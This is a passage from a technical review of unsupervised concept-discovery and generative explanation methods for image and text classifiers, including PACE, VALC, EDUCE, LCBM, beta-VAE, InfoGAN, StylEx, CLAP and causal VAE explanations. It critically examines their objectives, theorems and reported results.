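The faithfulness score is closer to what other papers call completeness. It measures whether the concepts suffice to predict the output, which they could do even if the network doesn't use them. PACE also has an advantage because it infers $\theta$ from the embeddings, the attention weights and the predicted class, even for test images, so the regression predicts the class from an input that the class helped to determine. The update divides the class's influence by the number of patches, so the effect on each patch is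 small, but it pushes every patch in the same direction. Withholding the class at test time would show how much of the 0.80 on Flower depends on it.

CRAFT's scores on the three real data sets are no better than guessing, which would give about 0.01 for 102 classes and 0.005 for 200. The low scores are probably due more to the test than to CRAFT. CRAFT extracts a separate dictionary for each class, so its tenth concept might be a beak for one species and a branch for another, but a single regression across all classes treats the tenth concept as the same thing every time. Schrodi and colleagues' UCBM, a single classifier built on CRAFT's concepts, is almost as accurate on CUB as the original network. Concepts of this kind therefore contain plenty of information about the class when the classifier can compare them across images.

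The stability test also favors PACE, which trains on images altered in the same way as those in the test. A method that gave every image the same explanation would get a perfect score of 0. PACE's explanations do differ between images, since its proportions predict the class fairly well. But a change of 0.05 is hard to judge without knowing how much $\theta$ differs between unrelated images.

The number of concepts in PACE must be chosen in advance. Wang and colleagues set it to 100 for every data set, including Color, after finding in preliminary trials that smaller numbers missed significant concepts and larger ones produced redundant ones. They suggest that a later version could determine the number automatically.

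### What the mutual-information theorem guarantees

Wang and colleagues support their objective with a theorem. Writing $\phi$ for the concepts of an image's patches and $\phi'$ for those of its altered copy, they show that

$$L \leq I(e;\, \theta, \phi) + I(\hat{y};\, \phi) + I(\phi;\, \phi') + C,$$

where $C$ is a constant. They conclude that maximising $L$ is equivalent to maximising the sum of the three mutual informations. The inequality does not imply this. It only says that the sum can't be lower than $L - C$, so raising $L$ raises a guaranteed minimum. If $C$ is zero and $L$ rises from 2 to 3, the sum could fall from 6 to 4 without violating the theorem. The concepts with the highest $L$ need not be those with the most information.

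In this form, the guarantee for the prediction term, $L_f \leq I(\hat{y}; \phi)$, is trivially true. $L_f$ is the expected logarithm of a probability, so it can't exceed zero, and mutual information is never negative, so the inequality holds even for concepts that carry no information about the prediction. The guarantee for the stability term is also trivial. The proof bounds the term by the overlap of two lists of proportions, which is at most 1, so a constant of 1 satisfies the inequality for any concepts.

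One can derive a more useful bound for the prediction term from the definition of mutual information. No classifier that sees only the concepts can have an average log-probability above $-H(\hat{y} \mid \phi)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[L_f] + H(\hat{y}) \leq I(\hat{y};\, \phi).$$

Because the network is already trained, $H(\hat{y})$ is fixed, so a higher $L_f$ guarantees more information about the prediction. This is a good reason to include the term, although having a higher $L_f$ is not equivalent to having more information.

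Concepts with the maximum information may still not be ones that people recognise. Re-mixing the latent variables invertibly, as in the 45-degree rotation of colour and size, doesn't change their mutual information with the embeddings, so only the normal distributions and the Dirichlet prior can favour one version over another.

### VALC: the counterpart for text

The same research group developed VALC, a version for language models. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested it on BERT in *Variational Language Concepts for Interpreting Foundation Language Models*. VALC keeps the Dirichlet mixture for each document and a normal distribution for each concept, but uses words instead of patches. It omits the terms for prediction and stability, so the concepts depend only on the embeddings and attention weights.

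Wang and colleagues compare three ways of counting words. A word's count can be one, as in LDA, its attention weight times a fixed document length, or its attention weight rescaled so that the counts add up to the document's true length. Words like "the" tend to receive little attention, so VALC can ignore them without a list of words to remove. In the published update rule, however, a word's count multiplies the probabilities of all concepts equally, so it cancels when they are normalised. The attention weight then has no direct effect on the word's own concept, but it does affect the document's mixture and the positions of the concepts. VALC's objective implies a different rule, with the count inside the exponent as in PACE.

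Short texts are a challenge for a model with so many parameters. M10, one of the three test collections, has 8,355 documents with an average of 5.9 words. With 100 concepts, each concept gets fewer than 500 words on average, while BERT's embeddings have 768 dimensions. The covariance of so few embeddings is singular, meaning that they have no spread in some directions. VALC avoids this by adding a prior on the means and covariances, which pulls the estimates towards preset values.

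VALC also comes with a procedure for removing concepts from an embedding $e$. It looks for the weighted average of the concept means that is closest to $e$,

$$\min_x \Big\lVert \sum_k x_k \mu_k - e \Big\rVert^2, \qquad x_k \geq 0, \quad \sum_k x_k = 1,$$

and then subtracts $\omega x_k \mu_k$, where $\omega$ sets the strength of the edit. In the earlier example with means 0 and 4, an embedding of 1 gets the weights 0.75 and 0.25. Removing the second concept with $\omega = 1$ leaves $1 - 0.25 \cdot 4 = 0$. Removing the first changes nothing because its mean is zero. The procedure treats the embedding as one quarter of the second concept, although the graphical model gave that concept a probability of only 0.02. The two parts of the method thus rely on different ideas of what it means for an embedding to contain a concept.

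To evaluate the concepts, the researchers trained a classifier on fixed BERT embeddings and measured its accuracy before and after removing one concept per document. Accuracy rose from 51.3% to 62.5% on 20 Newsgroups, from 69.7% to 80.7% on M10 and from 93.7% to 96.4% on BBC News. Fine-tuning all of BERT gave only slightly better results (64.4%, 82.5% and 97.8%). But the algorithm uses each document's correct label to choose the concept whose removal most reduces the classification error. With 100 candidates per document, this choice can correct some errors even if the concepts mean little. Removing a randomly chosen concept had almost no effect, but a fairer control would use the label to choose among 100 random vectors. Most of the gain on 20 Newsgroups and M10 came from adjusting $\omega$, since accuracy rose by less than four percentage points with $\omega = 1$.

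The faithfulness results are stronger evidence. A logistic regression on VALC's concepts reached 89.8% on 20 Newsgroups, 99.5% on M10 and 100% on BBC News, compared with 79.2%, 96.4% and 100% for CETopic, which clusters BERT's document embeddings with k-means. VALC's first two figures are far above the accuracy of fine-tuned BERT, so they presumably measure agreement with the classifier's predictions and not with the true topics. VALC does not use the predicted class to infer its concepts, so this test avoids the problem with PACE's score.

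Explanations of single errors are less certain. For example, BERT classified a document on petroleum chemistry as agriculture. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the word "air", which VALC had assigned to a farming concept. The association is plausible, but it does not show that the word caused the error.

### EDUCE: concepts with an excerpt as evidence

The same kind of latent variable can also be part of a classifier. Bouchacourt and Denoyer (2019), in *EDUCE*, built a text classifier that predicts only from a list of yes-or-no concepts, which it learns from class labels. They contrast it with LDA, which models how the text came about and so may find topics that are irrelevant to the task. For each concept $c$, EDUCE works as follows:

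1. A recurrent network reads the text and selects an excerpt of 3 to 10 consecutive words.
2. The model averages the excerpt's word vectors to get $s_c$ and draws the concept's value $z_c$ from a Bernoulli distribution, which is 1 with probability $\sigma(\alpha_c \cdot s_c)$ and 0 otherwise. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\alpha_c$ a learned vector.
3. A linear classifier predicts the class from all the values $z_c$.

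In a news item, the phrase "the government said" might activate a concept that a reader would call politics. A user can check the concept by reading the excerpts that activated it in different texts.

Nothing so far prevents two concepts from selecting the same kinds of excerpt. EDUCE therefore trains a second classifier to tell, from an excerpt alone, which concept it belongs to. Training minimises

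$$L_{\text{output}} + \lambda L_{\text{concept}},$$

where the first term is the error on the class and the second is the second classifier's error on excerpts whose concept is present. The "label" of such an excerpt is just the number of the concept that selected it, so it requires no human annotation. The inductive bias is that excerpts for one concept should resemble each other and differ from those for other concepts.

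On DBpedia, with 14 categories of encyclopaedia entry, EDUCE classified 97.0% of the texts correctly, compared with 98.8% for a network that reads the full text. On AG News, with four categories, the figures were 87.5% and 92.1%. Leaving out the concept loss raised EDUCE's accuracy by less than one percentage point on both datasets, but made the concepts much harder to distinguish. Without it, a classifier could identify the concept behind a DBpedia excerpt only 26% of the time, compared with 82% for the full model. A penalty on the number of active concepts helped less, raising this figure to 44%, and also reduced accuracy in classifying the texts.

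EDUCE trains its concepts to do what the 82% measures, so the score does not establish that readers would agree on what each concept means. Averaging the word vectors also ignores their order, which makes it hard to distinguish "A criticises B" from "B criticises A". The network that selects the excerpts reads the whole text, so it could select an excerpt to signal the class even if the excerpt does not express the concept well. The concept loss makes this harder but does not prevent it.

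### LCBM: yes-or-no concepts with embeddings

De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, applied Bernoulli concepts to images. Their learnable concept-based model (LCBM) does have a generative model. It assumes that the concepts $c$ produce both the image $x$ and the class $y$:

$$p(x, y) = \int p(x \mid c)\, p(y \mid c)\, p(c)\, dc .$$

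Given the concepts, the image and the class are independent, so everything that the image reveals about the class has to pass through the concepts. Training maximises the ELBO

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x \mid c)] + \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(y \mid c)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(c \mid x)\,\|\,p(c)\big).$$

De Santis and colleagues match each term to a requirement. The concepts should represent the image well enough to reconstruct it, suffice to predict the class, and correspond to concepts that people understand. The third match is doubtful, because the KL term controls how often each concept is active, and a concept can be active in a fifth of all images without meaning anything to a person.

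A frozen, pre-trained network first turns the image into features. For each concept $j$, a small network then computes an embedding $c_j$ with 128 dimensions and compares it with a learned prototype $t_j$. The concept is present with probability

$$\pi_j = \sigma(c_j \cdot t_j).$$

The prior sets the share of images in which a concept should be active, for example 0.2. Applying it to each image separately would push every probability towards 0.2, even when the concept is clearly present or absent. LCBM therefore applies it to the average probability over a batch. If a concept is certainly present in two of ten images and certainly absent in the other eight, the average meets the target and the penalty is zero, whereas the ordinary KL term would average 0.5 per image. This lets the probabilities move closer to 0 or 1, but because the penalty is smaller, the objective is no longer guaranteed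 to be a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

For each class $i$, the score is a weighted sum of the concept values $\hat{c}_j$,

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, \hat{c}_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \phi_i(c_j),$$

where $\phi_i$ is now a small network. In an ordinary linear classifier, "dark wings" has the same weight for "crow" in every image. In LCBM, the weight depends on the concept's embedding, so it can vary from image to image.

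The table gives the accuracies when a ResNet-18 network extracts the features. The black box is the same kind of network trained without concepts, and the last column gives the best accuracy among five other concept-based models, including the self-explaining network and Label-free CBM.

| Data set | Concepts | Black box | LCBM | Best other concept model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, even or odd | 10 | 98.6% | 97.3% | 98.0% |
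| Handwritten digits, sum of two | 10 | 73.5% | 75.4% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 81.5% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 59.5% | 57.9% | 50.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 30 | 57.6% | 57.8% | 43.1% |
| Skin lesions | 14 | 82.2% | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| CUB | 112 | 68.0% | 60.5% | 58.8% |

LCBM loses no more than 1 to 2% compared with the black box on six of the seven data sets, but it loses 7.4 percentage points on CUB. De Santis and colleagues state that the loss never exceeds 1 to 2%. With a vision transformer, the loss on CUB shrinks to 0.6 points (78.7% for the black box and 78.1% for LCBM). LCBM's advantage over the other concept models is largest when there are few concepts for many classes, as on Tiny ImageNet (200 classes).

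Much of this advantage probably comes from the embeddings. Each active concept passes on 128 numbers in addition to the fact that it is present, so the 112 concepts on CUB have 14,336 numbers in total. The only term in the objective that limits what these numbers can contain is the one that matches each embedding to its prototype. An embedding for "wings" could therefore hold enough information about the rest of the bird to identify its species, which would be concept leakage. The explanation would still list "wings" with a large weight, but a user could not see why the weight was large. Bernoulli concepts without embeddings, as in EDUCE, allow much less leakage.

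To test whether the predictions depend on the concepts, De Santis and colleagues switched concepts on and off at random. Accuracy fell clearly on five data sets but changed little for skin lesions and for even and odd digits. The drop does not rule out leakage, because switching a concept off also removes its embedding, and switching one on replaces its embedding with the prototype. A more specific test would keep the concepts' values and replace only each active concept's embedding with its prototype. Any accuracy lost would have depended on details in the embeddings that the concepts' values do not include.

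## Generative models whose latent variables serve as concepts

People interpret a cluster or a direction in embedding space by looking at images that score highly on it. With an image generator, they can test a concept more directly by changing one latent variable, keeping the others fixed and watching how the image changes. If raising a variable darkens the wings of every bird and changes nothing else, that variable is a candidate for the concept "wing colour". The resulting series of images, called a latent traversal, can also show properties that have no image region of their own, such as size.

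This approach assumes that people would recognise the variables a generator needs. Yeh and colleagues point out that it is also limited to specially built generative models, whereas concept vectors can describe almost any network. A traversal explains a classifier only if something connects the generator to that classifier.

### A heavier penalty in the VAE

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, multiply the KL term of the ELBO by a number $\beta$:

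$$L = \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

With $\beta = 1$, this is the ordinary VAE. A larger $\beta$ pushes each image's posterior closer to the prior, in which the latent variables are independent. It also limits how much information the latent variables can carry about the image.

This could favour colour and size over their 45-degree rotation, even though both fit the pictures equally well. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) attributes this to the encoder, which outputs a variance for each latent variable but no covariances. Suppose an image determines a bird's colour with a variance of 0.01 and its size with a variance of 0.25, because colour affects more pixels. If the latent variables are colour and size, the encoder can represent this uncertainty exactly. After the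 rotation, the errors in the two variables are correlated, and the encoder's best approximation is a variance of 0.019 for both, which lowers the ordinary ELBO by 0.96. If the image determined colour and size equally well, the rotation would not lower the ELBO.

This explanation does not cover all the results. Horizontal and vertical position affect about the same number of pixels, so a single latent variable should be able to combine them, yet Higgins and colleagues found them in separate variables. They call such alignment very common but not guaranteed.

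They tested the method on 737,280 images of hearts, ovals and squares that differ in position, size and rotation. For each test case, they generated pairs of images that share the value of one factor, and a linear classifier had to identify this factor from the average differences between the latent variables. The classifier was right 99.2% of the time with $\beta = 4$, 61.6% with an ordinary VAE and 84.9% with PCA. The result for PCA suggests that a high score does not require one variable per factor, since the classifier can combine several. The result for $\beta = 4$ is also weak evidence about performance on other data. In the larger experiment by Locatello and colleagues, the random seed strongly affected the scores.

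The penalty makes reconstructions worse. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) traces this to the two parts of the KL term. Averaged over all images, the term equals

$$I(x; z) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where $q(z)$ is the distribution of the latent variables over the whole data set. Penalising the second part encourages independence. Penalising the first removes information that the decoder needs to draw the image.

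Burgess and colleagues tested which information a model keeps when it can keep only a little. They gave a simplified model the true factors of the shape images and slowly raised the amount of information it could pass on. At 3.1 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), its reconstructions showed only the position of the shape. Size appeared by 7.3 nats, the kind of shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. The factors appear in order of their effect on the pixels, which may differ from their importance to a person or a classifier. In a bird photograph, a heavily penalised VAE might encode the foliage and lose the beak. Burgess and colleagues propose raising the information limit gradually during training, and report that this improves reconstruction without losing the disentanglement.

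Some variables still change several things at once. On photographs of celebrities, one variable turned an elderly man into a younger woman. If the collection contains many older men and young women, encoding age and sex in a single variable is efficient, even though they are separate concepts. The choice of $\beta$ also depends on people, since Higgins and colleagues recommend choosing it with a few factor labels or by looking at the traversals. They used 4 for the shapes and 250 for the celebrities, and found that setting it too high mixes the factors again.

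### Controls in adversarial generators

A generative adversarial network (GAN) usually produces sharper images than a VAE. It trains a generator to turn random numbers into images, and a discriminator to tell these images from real ones. This training does not constrain how the generator uses its random numbers, so a single number need not control anything recognisable.

Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, therefore split the generator's input into noise $z$ and a short code $c$, and reward mutual information between the code and the image:

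$$\min_G \max_D \; V(D, G) - \lambda\, I\big(c;\, G(z, c)\big).$$

Here $V$ is the usual GAN objective. The mutual information is hard to compute, so another network, $Q$, learns to predict the code $c$ from the image $x$. Training can then maximise $\mathbb{E}[\log Q(c \mid x)] + H(c)$, which is a lower bound on the mutual information.

For handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues used one code with ten equally likely values and two continuous codes. The bound for the ten-valued code quickly reached its maximum of $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ nats, so its value could be recovered almost perfectly from the images. Each value mostly produced one digit. After the researchers matched values to digits, the code classified real digits with an error rate of 5%. The continuous codes controlled slant and width.

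Much of this success may come from giving the code ten equally likely values, which suits a collection of ten digits. For most collections, nobody knows the right number of values. Maximising mutual information also does not by itself make the groups match the digits, because any division of the images into ten equally common groups scores 2.30 if $Q$ can recognise the groups.

GANs can also fail to reproduce part of their training data. Higgins and colleagues found that InfoGAN generated the hearts, ovals and squares inaccurately, possibly because GANs often learn only some of the kinds of image in that data. If a generator never generates hooked beaks, none of its variables can represent them.

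InfoGAN builds its codes in during training. Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, instead search for directions in a finished GAN. They learn a set of directions $a_1, \dots, a_K$ together with a second network, the reconstructor. In each training step, the GAN draws one image from a random latent vector $z$ and another from $z + \varepsilon a_k$, where $\varepsilon$ is a random distance. The reconstructor sees both images and has to guess $k$ and $\varepsilon$. Training minimises

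$$L_{\text{direction}}(k, \hat{k}) + 0.25\, |\varepsilon - \hat{\varepsilon}| ,$$

where the first term is the classification error. The directions therefore become ones whose effects are easy to tell apart. The second term keeps the effects gradual. Without a limit on the length of the directions, they often grew until almost every starting image turned into the same picture, which makes the direction easy to guess but useless as a concept.

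Voynov and Babenko found a direction that removes the background and used it to produce training data for a network that outlines the main object. They present such discoveries as an advantage of their method over supervised searches, which only return directions that researchers already expect. They asked eleven people with a background in machine learning to judge whether each direction worked consistently and changed one easily interpreted thing.

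Two changes can be easy to tell apart even when each mixes several concepts. For example, "darker and larger" and "darker and smaller" can be as easy to distinguish as "darker" and "larger". The method can favour the single-concept pair only if the GAN already makes that pair easier to recognise.

Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) use PCA for the same purpose in *GANSpace*. They draw many random inputs, compute the activations in an early part of the generator, and use the directions of greatest variation as controls. Applying a control to only some layers can separate effects that would otherwise occur together. The method is quick, but a PCA direction can combine several properties, as happened with fur and grass.

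All these directions describe the GAN. The direction that removes the background does not show whether a bird classifier uses the background, or even whether the classifier can detect it.

### StylEx: a classifier in the training loop

Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining in Style*, connect the generator to the classifier they want to explain. Their method, StylEx, trains a StyleGAN2, a GAN whose layers are controlled by a long list of numbers called style coordinates. An encoder turns a photograph $x$ into a latent vector, and the generator rebuilds the photograph from this vector and the classifier's output $C(x)$. In addition to the GAN loss and the reconstruction error, training penalises

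$$\mathrm{KL}\big(C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\big),$$

where $x'$ is the rebuilt photograph. If the generator leaves out the spots by which the classifier recognises a sick leaf, the penalty rises even if the spots cover only a few pixels. This corrects the bias towards large visual changes that limits the beta-VAE.

StylEx then ranks the style coordinates by their effect on the score for a class, such as "dog":

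1. Take images that the classifier does not assign to the class. Raise and lower each coordinate in every image and record the change in the class score.
2. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase, ignoring coordinates that raise the score in both directions.
3. Remove the images in which this one change raised the score by more than a set threshold, and repeat with the others.

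Because of the last step, later coordinates tend to cover images that earlier ones do not explain. For a single photograph, the method can also look for a small set of coordinates that together change the classifier's answer.

Lang and colleagues tested the coordinates in a two-part human study. In one part, participants saw two animations of the same coordinate changing in different images, then picked which of two further animations showed that coordinate. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. With the top six coordinates, participants were right 98% of the time for a classifier of perceived age, 96% for perceived gender, 93% for cats and dogs, and 92% for sick and healthy leaves. With coordinates chosen by an earlier method in an ordinary StyleGAN2, they were right 85%, 78%, 65% and 91% of the time, respectively.

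In the other part, different participants described the change in one to four words. All used the word "glasses" for the top coordinate of the age classifier. For all but one StylEx coordinate, the descriptions all shared a word, compared with fewer than half of the earlier method's coordinates. This is good evidence that people see the same change, but it covers only faces, cats and dogs, which the researchers chose because lay people know them well. The main text does not give the number of participants.

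For each classifier, Lang and colleagues changed up to ten coordinates in each of 1,000 random images. The table gives the share of images for which the classifier's answer changed.

| Classifier | StylEx | StylEx without the classifier in training | Earlier coordinate method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Age of a face | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Sick and healthy leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
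| Gender of a face | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Cats and dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |

For faces, nearly all the gain comes from the ranking, because an ordinary generator already represents the features these classifiers use. For retinal photographs, the generator trained without the classifier produced only healthy eyes, so none of its coordinates could show the disease. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten coordinates was rarely enough to change the classifier's answer, though changing forty did so for 94% of the images.

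When the classifier's answer changes, the visible change in the image may not be the cause. Classifiers can react to slight pixel patterns that people cannot see, and the KL penalty rewards the generator for reproducing the classifier's output by any means, including such patterns. A coordinate that adds glasses might also add one of these patterns. One could check this by adding glasses another way, such as by editing the photograph, and comparing the effect.

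### CLAP: a classifier on the VAE's own variables

StylEx explains an existing classifier. A classifier can instead be built to predict from the generator's latent variables, so that the concepts shown in the traversals are also the ones it uses. *Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders* (Taeb, Ruggeri et al., 2022) does this with a VAE called CLAP. CLAP divides the latent variables into core variables $z_c$, which depend on the class, and style variables $z_s$, which do not. In chest x-rays, the shape of the lungs might be a core variable and the type of scanner a style variable.

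CLAP maximises

$$L = L_p + L_{cl} - \lambda \rho .$$

$L_p$ is an ELBO for the image and its class together. Its encoder takes only the image as input, and a simple classifier (a linear one in the experiments) predicts the class from the core variables. Alone, this term allows any linear re-mixing of the concepts. $L_{cl}$ is an ELBO for the image given its class. Its encoder takes both as input, so the class can help to identify the variables, as the island does in the iVAE. The two encoders share a decoder, which forces them to use the same latent variables. After training, prediction uses only the encoder that does not need the class. The penalty $\rho$ keeps the number of variables small.

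Taeb and colleagues prove that the learned core variables equal the true ones up to order and scale, and that they predict the class as well as the full image does. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a perfectly maximised objective and the following conditions:

- The image is a continuous one-to-one function of the latent variables, without noise.
- Within each class, the core variables are independent and normal. The style variables have the same distribution in every class.
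- Between some two classes, the variance of every core variable changes, and each changes by a different factor.
- The model has at least as many core and style variables as the true process.
- The best possible classifier on the true core variables is of the simple kind that CLAP uses.

However, the proof relies on the false claim that a continuous one-to-one map must be linear if it turns normal distributions into normal distributions. Rotating each point about the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin leaves a standard normal distribution unchanged, but this map is not linear.

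Two classes do not always exclude such maps either. Suppose colour and size have variances 1 and 1 in one species and 4 and 2 in another, with the same means. This meets the condition on the variances. The points where the ratio of the two densities has a given value form an ellipse. Sliding all points along their ellipses, at speeds chosen to keep both distributions the same, mixes colour and size. A third species with suitably different variances would prevent this, because its ellipses cross the others. The guarantee therefore seems to need more varied classes than the theorem states. This fits one of the paper's tests, in which CLAP recovered the concepts less well with only one yes-or-no label.

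Taeb and colleagues tested CLAP with several labels on three collections of simple objects, generating the labels from factors such as shape, size and colour. CLAP predicted these labels with over 99% accuracy, and its traversals showed the same factors. The test favoured CLAP because the labels depended on exactly the concepts it had to find.

When trained with $L_p$ alone, the model still predicted accurately, but traversing one latent variable changed several factors at once. Without the penalty $\rho$, the model used some variables to draw the image and others to predict the class. A user would then see clear changes in the image when traversing variables that don't affect the prediction, and no change when traversing the ones that do.

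On chest x-rays with labels for 14 diseases, CLAP reached an accuracy of 90.3%, compared with 89.8% for an earlier VAE. As with the CUB attributes, a model that always answered "absent" would also score well. In CLAP's traversals, heart shape and lung shape changed separately, while the earlier VAE changed them together. The changes were subtle, and there were no true factors to compare them with. Heart and lung shape may also both depend on a patient's build, which would violate CLAP's assumption that they are independent within a disease. CLAP's images are less sharp than a GAN's, which matters when a diagnosis depends on fine detail.

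### Images composed of reusable parts

In the methods above, a fixed list of variables describes every image. Others treat an image as a combination of parts that can also appear in other images. Du, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Learning of Compositional Energy Concepts*, introduced COMET, which represents each concept by an energy function. This function gives an image a low value if the image fits the concept. An encoder computes several codes $z_1, \dots, z_K$ from an image, and the method rebuilds the image by searching for the one with the lowest total energy:

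$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \sum_{k} E(x; z_k).$$

Training minimises the difference between $\hat{x}$ and the original.

For an image with two pixels $p$ and $q$, one energy might be $(p - 1)^2$ and the other $q^2$. Their sum is lowest at $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, so each energy determines one pixel. An energy can also depend on all pixels, so the same method can represent both objects and properties of the whole scene, such as lighting. To combine the object in one picture with the lighting in another, one adds the corresponding energies and searches for the image with the lowest sum.

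The reconstruction does not determine how to divide the image, though. A single energy $(p - 1)^2 + q^2$, with the other equal to zero, would give the same two pixels. The limited size of each code encourages the model to spread the information across the codes, but it may not divide the information as people would.

Diffusion models allow similar combinations with much more realistic images. They learn to estimate the noise in a corrupted image, and they generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it in small steps. In a text-to-image model, the estimate also depends on a prompt, which the model represents by a vector for each token. Liu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Compositional Concepts Discovery with Text-to-Image Generative Models*, keep such a model fixed and learn new vectors $c_1, \dots, c_K$ from a collection of images without captions. They combine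 the noise estimates as

$$\hat{\epsilon}(x_t) = \epsilon(x_t) + \sum_k w_k \big[\epsilon(x_t \mid c_k) - \epsilon(x_t)\big],$$

where $x_t$ is the noisy image, $\epsilon(x_t)$ the estimate without a prompt and $w_k$ the weight of concept $k$ in this image. Training adjusts the vectors and weights until $\hat{\epsilon}$ matches the noise that was added. The vectors found in this way captured object classes in ImageNet pictures, styles in paintings, and objects and lighting in kitchens, and the researchers could combine them in new images. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) also uses discovered concepts to produce new combinations.

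The collection has no labels, but the diffusion model learned from images with captions, so its token vectors already reflect distinctions that people make in words. This probably helps the new vectors look meaningful. A new vector can still combine an object with its usual background if the two always occur together in the collection. Like a direction in a GAN, a new vector describes the generator, so it does not show how a separate classifier works.

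*Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) applies diffusion models to that problem. It uses an existing text-to-image model, so unlike StylEx, it does not have to train a new generator for every classifier. It can also explain classifiers of whole scenes, such as one that separates modern from traditional architecture. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, supplies a hierarchical vocabulary of properties to test, so the concepts have names from the start. However, the method misses any property that is not in the vocabulary. This is a serious limit in fields where the relevant differences have no names yet. The microscopic variations between cells that *DiffEx* (2025) uses diffusion models to identify may be an example.

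## Causal constraints on concepts

StylEx trains its image generator first and only then ranks the controls by their effect on a classifier. Other methods include this effect in the training objective, so that the generator learns controls that change the classifier's output. In these methods, a concept is causal if changing it changes the output. In some other models, "causal" refers to links among the concepts themselves or from the concepts to the data, such as the effect of a bird's sex on its colour and size. A concept can be causal in one sense but not the other. Sex can affect colour in real birds even if a classifier ignores both, and a classifier can depend on the branch a bird sits on even though branches do not determine species.

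### Latent factors that change the output

O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, explain a finished classifier with a VAE that has two groups of latent variables. The causal factors $\alpha$ should change the classifier's output $Y$, while the other factors $\beta$ describe the rest of the image. The generator $g$ turns both into an image $g(\alpha, \beta)$, which the classifier turns into a probability for each class. Training maximises

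$$C(\alpha, Y) + \lambda\, D\big(p(g(\alpha, \beta)),\, p(X)\big).$$

The first term is the causal influence of $\alpha$ on $Y$. The second, which is the ELBO in the experiments, measures how closely the generated images match the distribution of real ones. Without it, the generator could change the output by producing images unlike any in the data. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues compare this to telling a loan applicant that a negative number of late payments would have secured the loan.

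They measure causal influence by information flow, which Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani introduced in 2008. It has the same form as mutual information but uses interventions instead of observations:

$$I(\alpha \to Y) = \int p(\alpha) \sum_y p(y \mid do(\alpha)) \log \frac{p(y \mid do(\alpha))}{\int p(\alpha')\, p(y \mid do(\alpha'))\, d\alpha'}\, d\alpha .$$

To see when the two quantities agree, compare what happens to $\beta$ in each case:

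$$p(y \mid \alpha) = \int p(y \mid \alpha, \beta)\, p(\beta \mid \alpha)\, d\beta, \qquad p(y \mid do(\alpha)) = \int p(y \mid \alpha, \beta)\, p(\beta)\, d\beta .$$

Observing $\alpha$ can reveal something about $\beta$, but setting $\alpha$ from outside cannot. If the two are independent, $p(\beta \mid \alpha) = p(\beta)$, so $y$ has the same distribution whether $\alpha$ is observed or set, and $I(\alpha \to Y) = I(\alpha; Y)$.

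If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are dependent, mutual information and information flow can differ as much as possible. Suppose half of all birds have both a hooked beak and dark wings, the other half have neither, and a binary classifier depends only on the wings. The mutual information between beak and output is then 1 bit, but the information flow from the beak is zero. The VAE avoids this problem for generated images because its prior makes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ independent. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues acknowledge that the causal interpretation depends on this modelling choice.

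With independent factors, the flow is easy to calculate. Let $\alpha$ be a switch that is on half the time, and let the classifier have two equally common answers. If the switch fixes the answer, the flow is 1 bit. If it fixes the answer only 90% of the time, in both positions, the remaining uncertainty is

$$-0.9 \log_2 0.9 - 0.1 \log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47,$$

and the flow is 0.53 bits. During training, the method estimates the flow by sampling many values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, generating the images and averaging the classifier's outputs. This works for any classifier that supplies class probabilities and their gradients.

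In a simple case, the data consist of independent standard normal variables and the generator is linear. If the classifier depends on one weighted sum of these variables, the best causal factor points in the direction of the weights, and the other factors are at right angles to it. The result is different if the classifier answers "yes" only when two features are present, such as dark wings and a hooked beak, and there are two causal factors. With a small $\lambda$, both factors turn towards the diagonal, "darker and more hooked", because this direction changes the output most. A larger $\lambda$ pushes them apart, because two factors that point the same way cannot reproduce the data.

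Even when the two factors are at right angles, they need not be wing colour and beak shape, because rotating them together leaves the objective unchanged, as in the VAE example. The objective separates factors that affect the classifier's output from those that don't, but it doesn't separate the causal factors from one another. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues describe the first separation as their aim and do not claim that each factor matches a meaningful feature.

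To choose the number of factors, they first train without the causal term and add factors until the fit stops improving. They then make factors causal, one at a time, until the total causal influence stops growing. For a classifier of handwritten 3s and 8s, this gave one causal factor and seven others. Changing the causal factor turned 3s into 8s, while changing the others altered features such as slant and thickness without affecting the classification.

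For a classifier of T-shirts, dresses and coats, randomising either of the two causal factors clearly reduced accuracy, while randomising any of the four other factors hardly changed it. This confirms that the training worked as intended, but it is not evidence that people would recognise the factors, which the researchers only inspected by eye.

### Switches for the strokes of a letter

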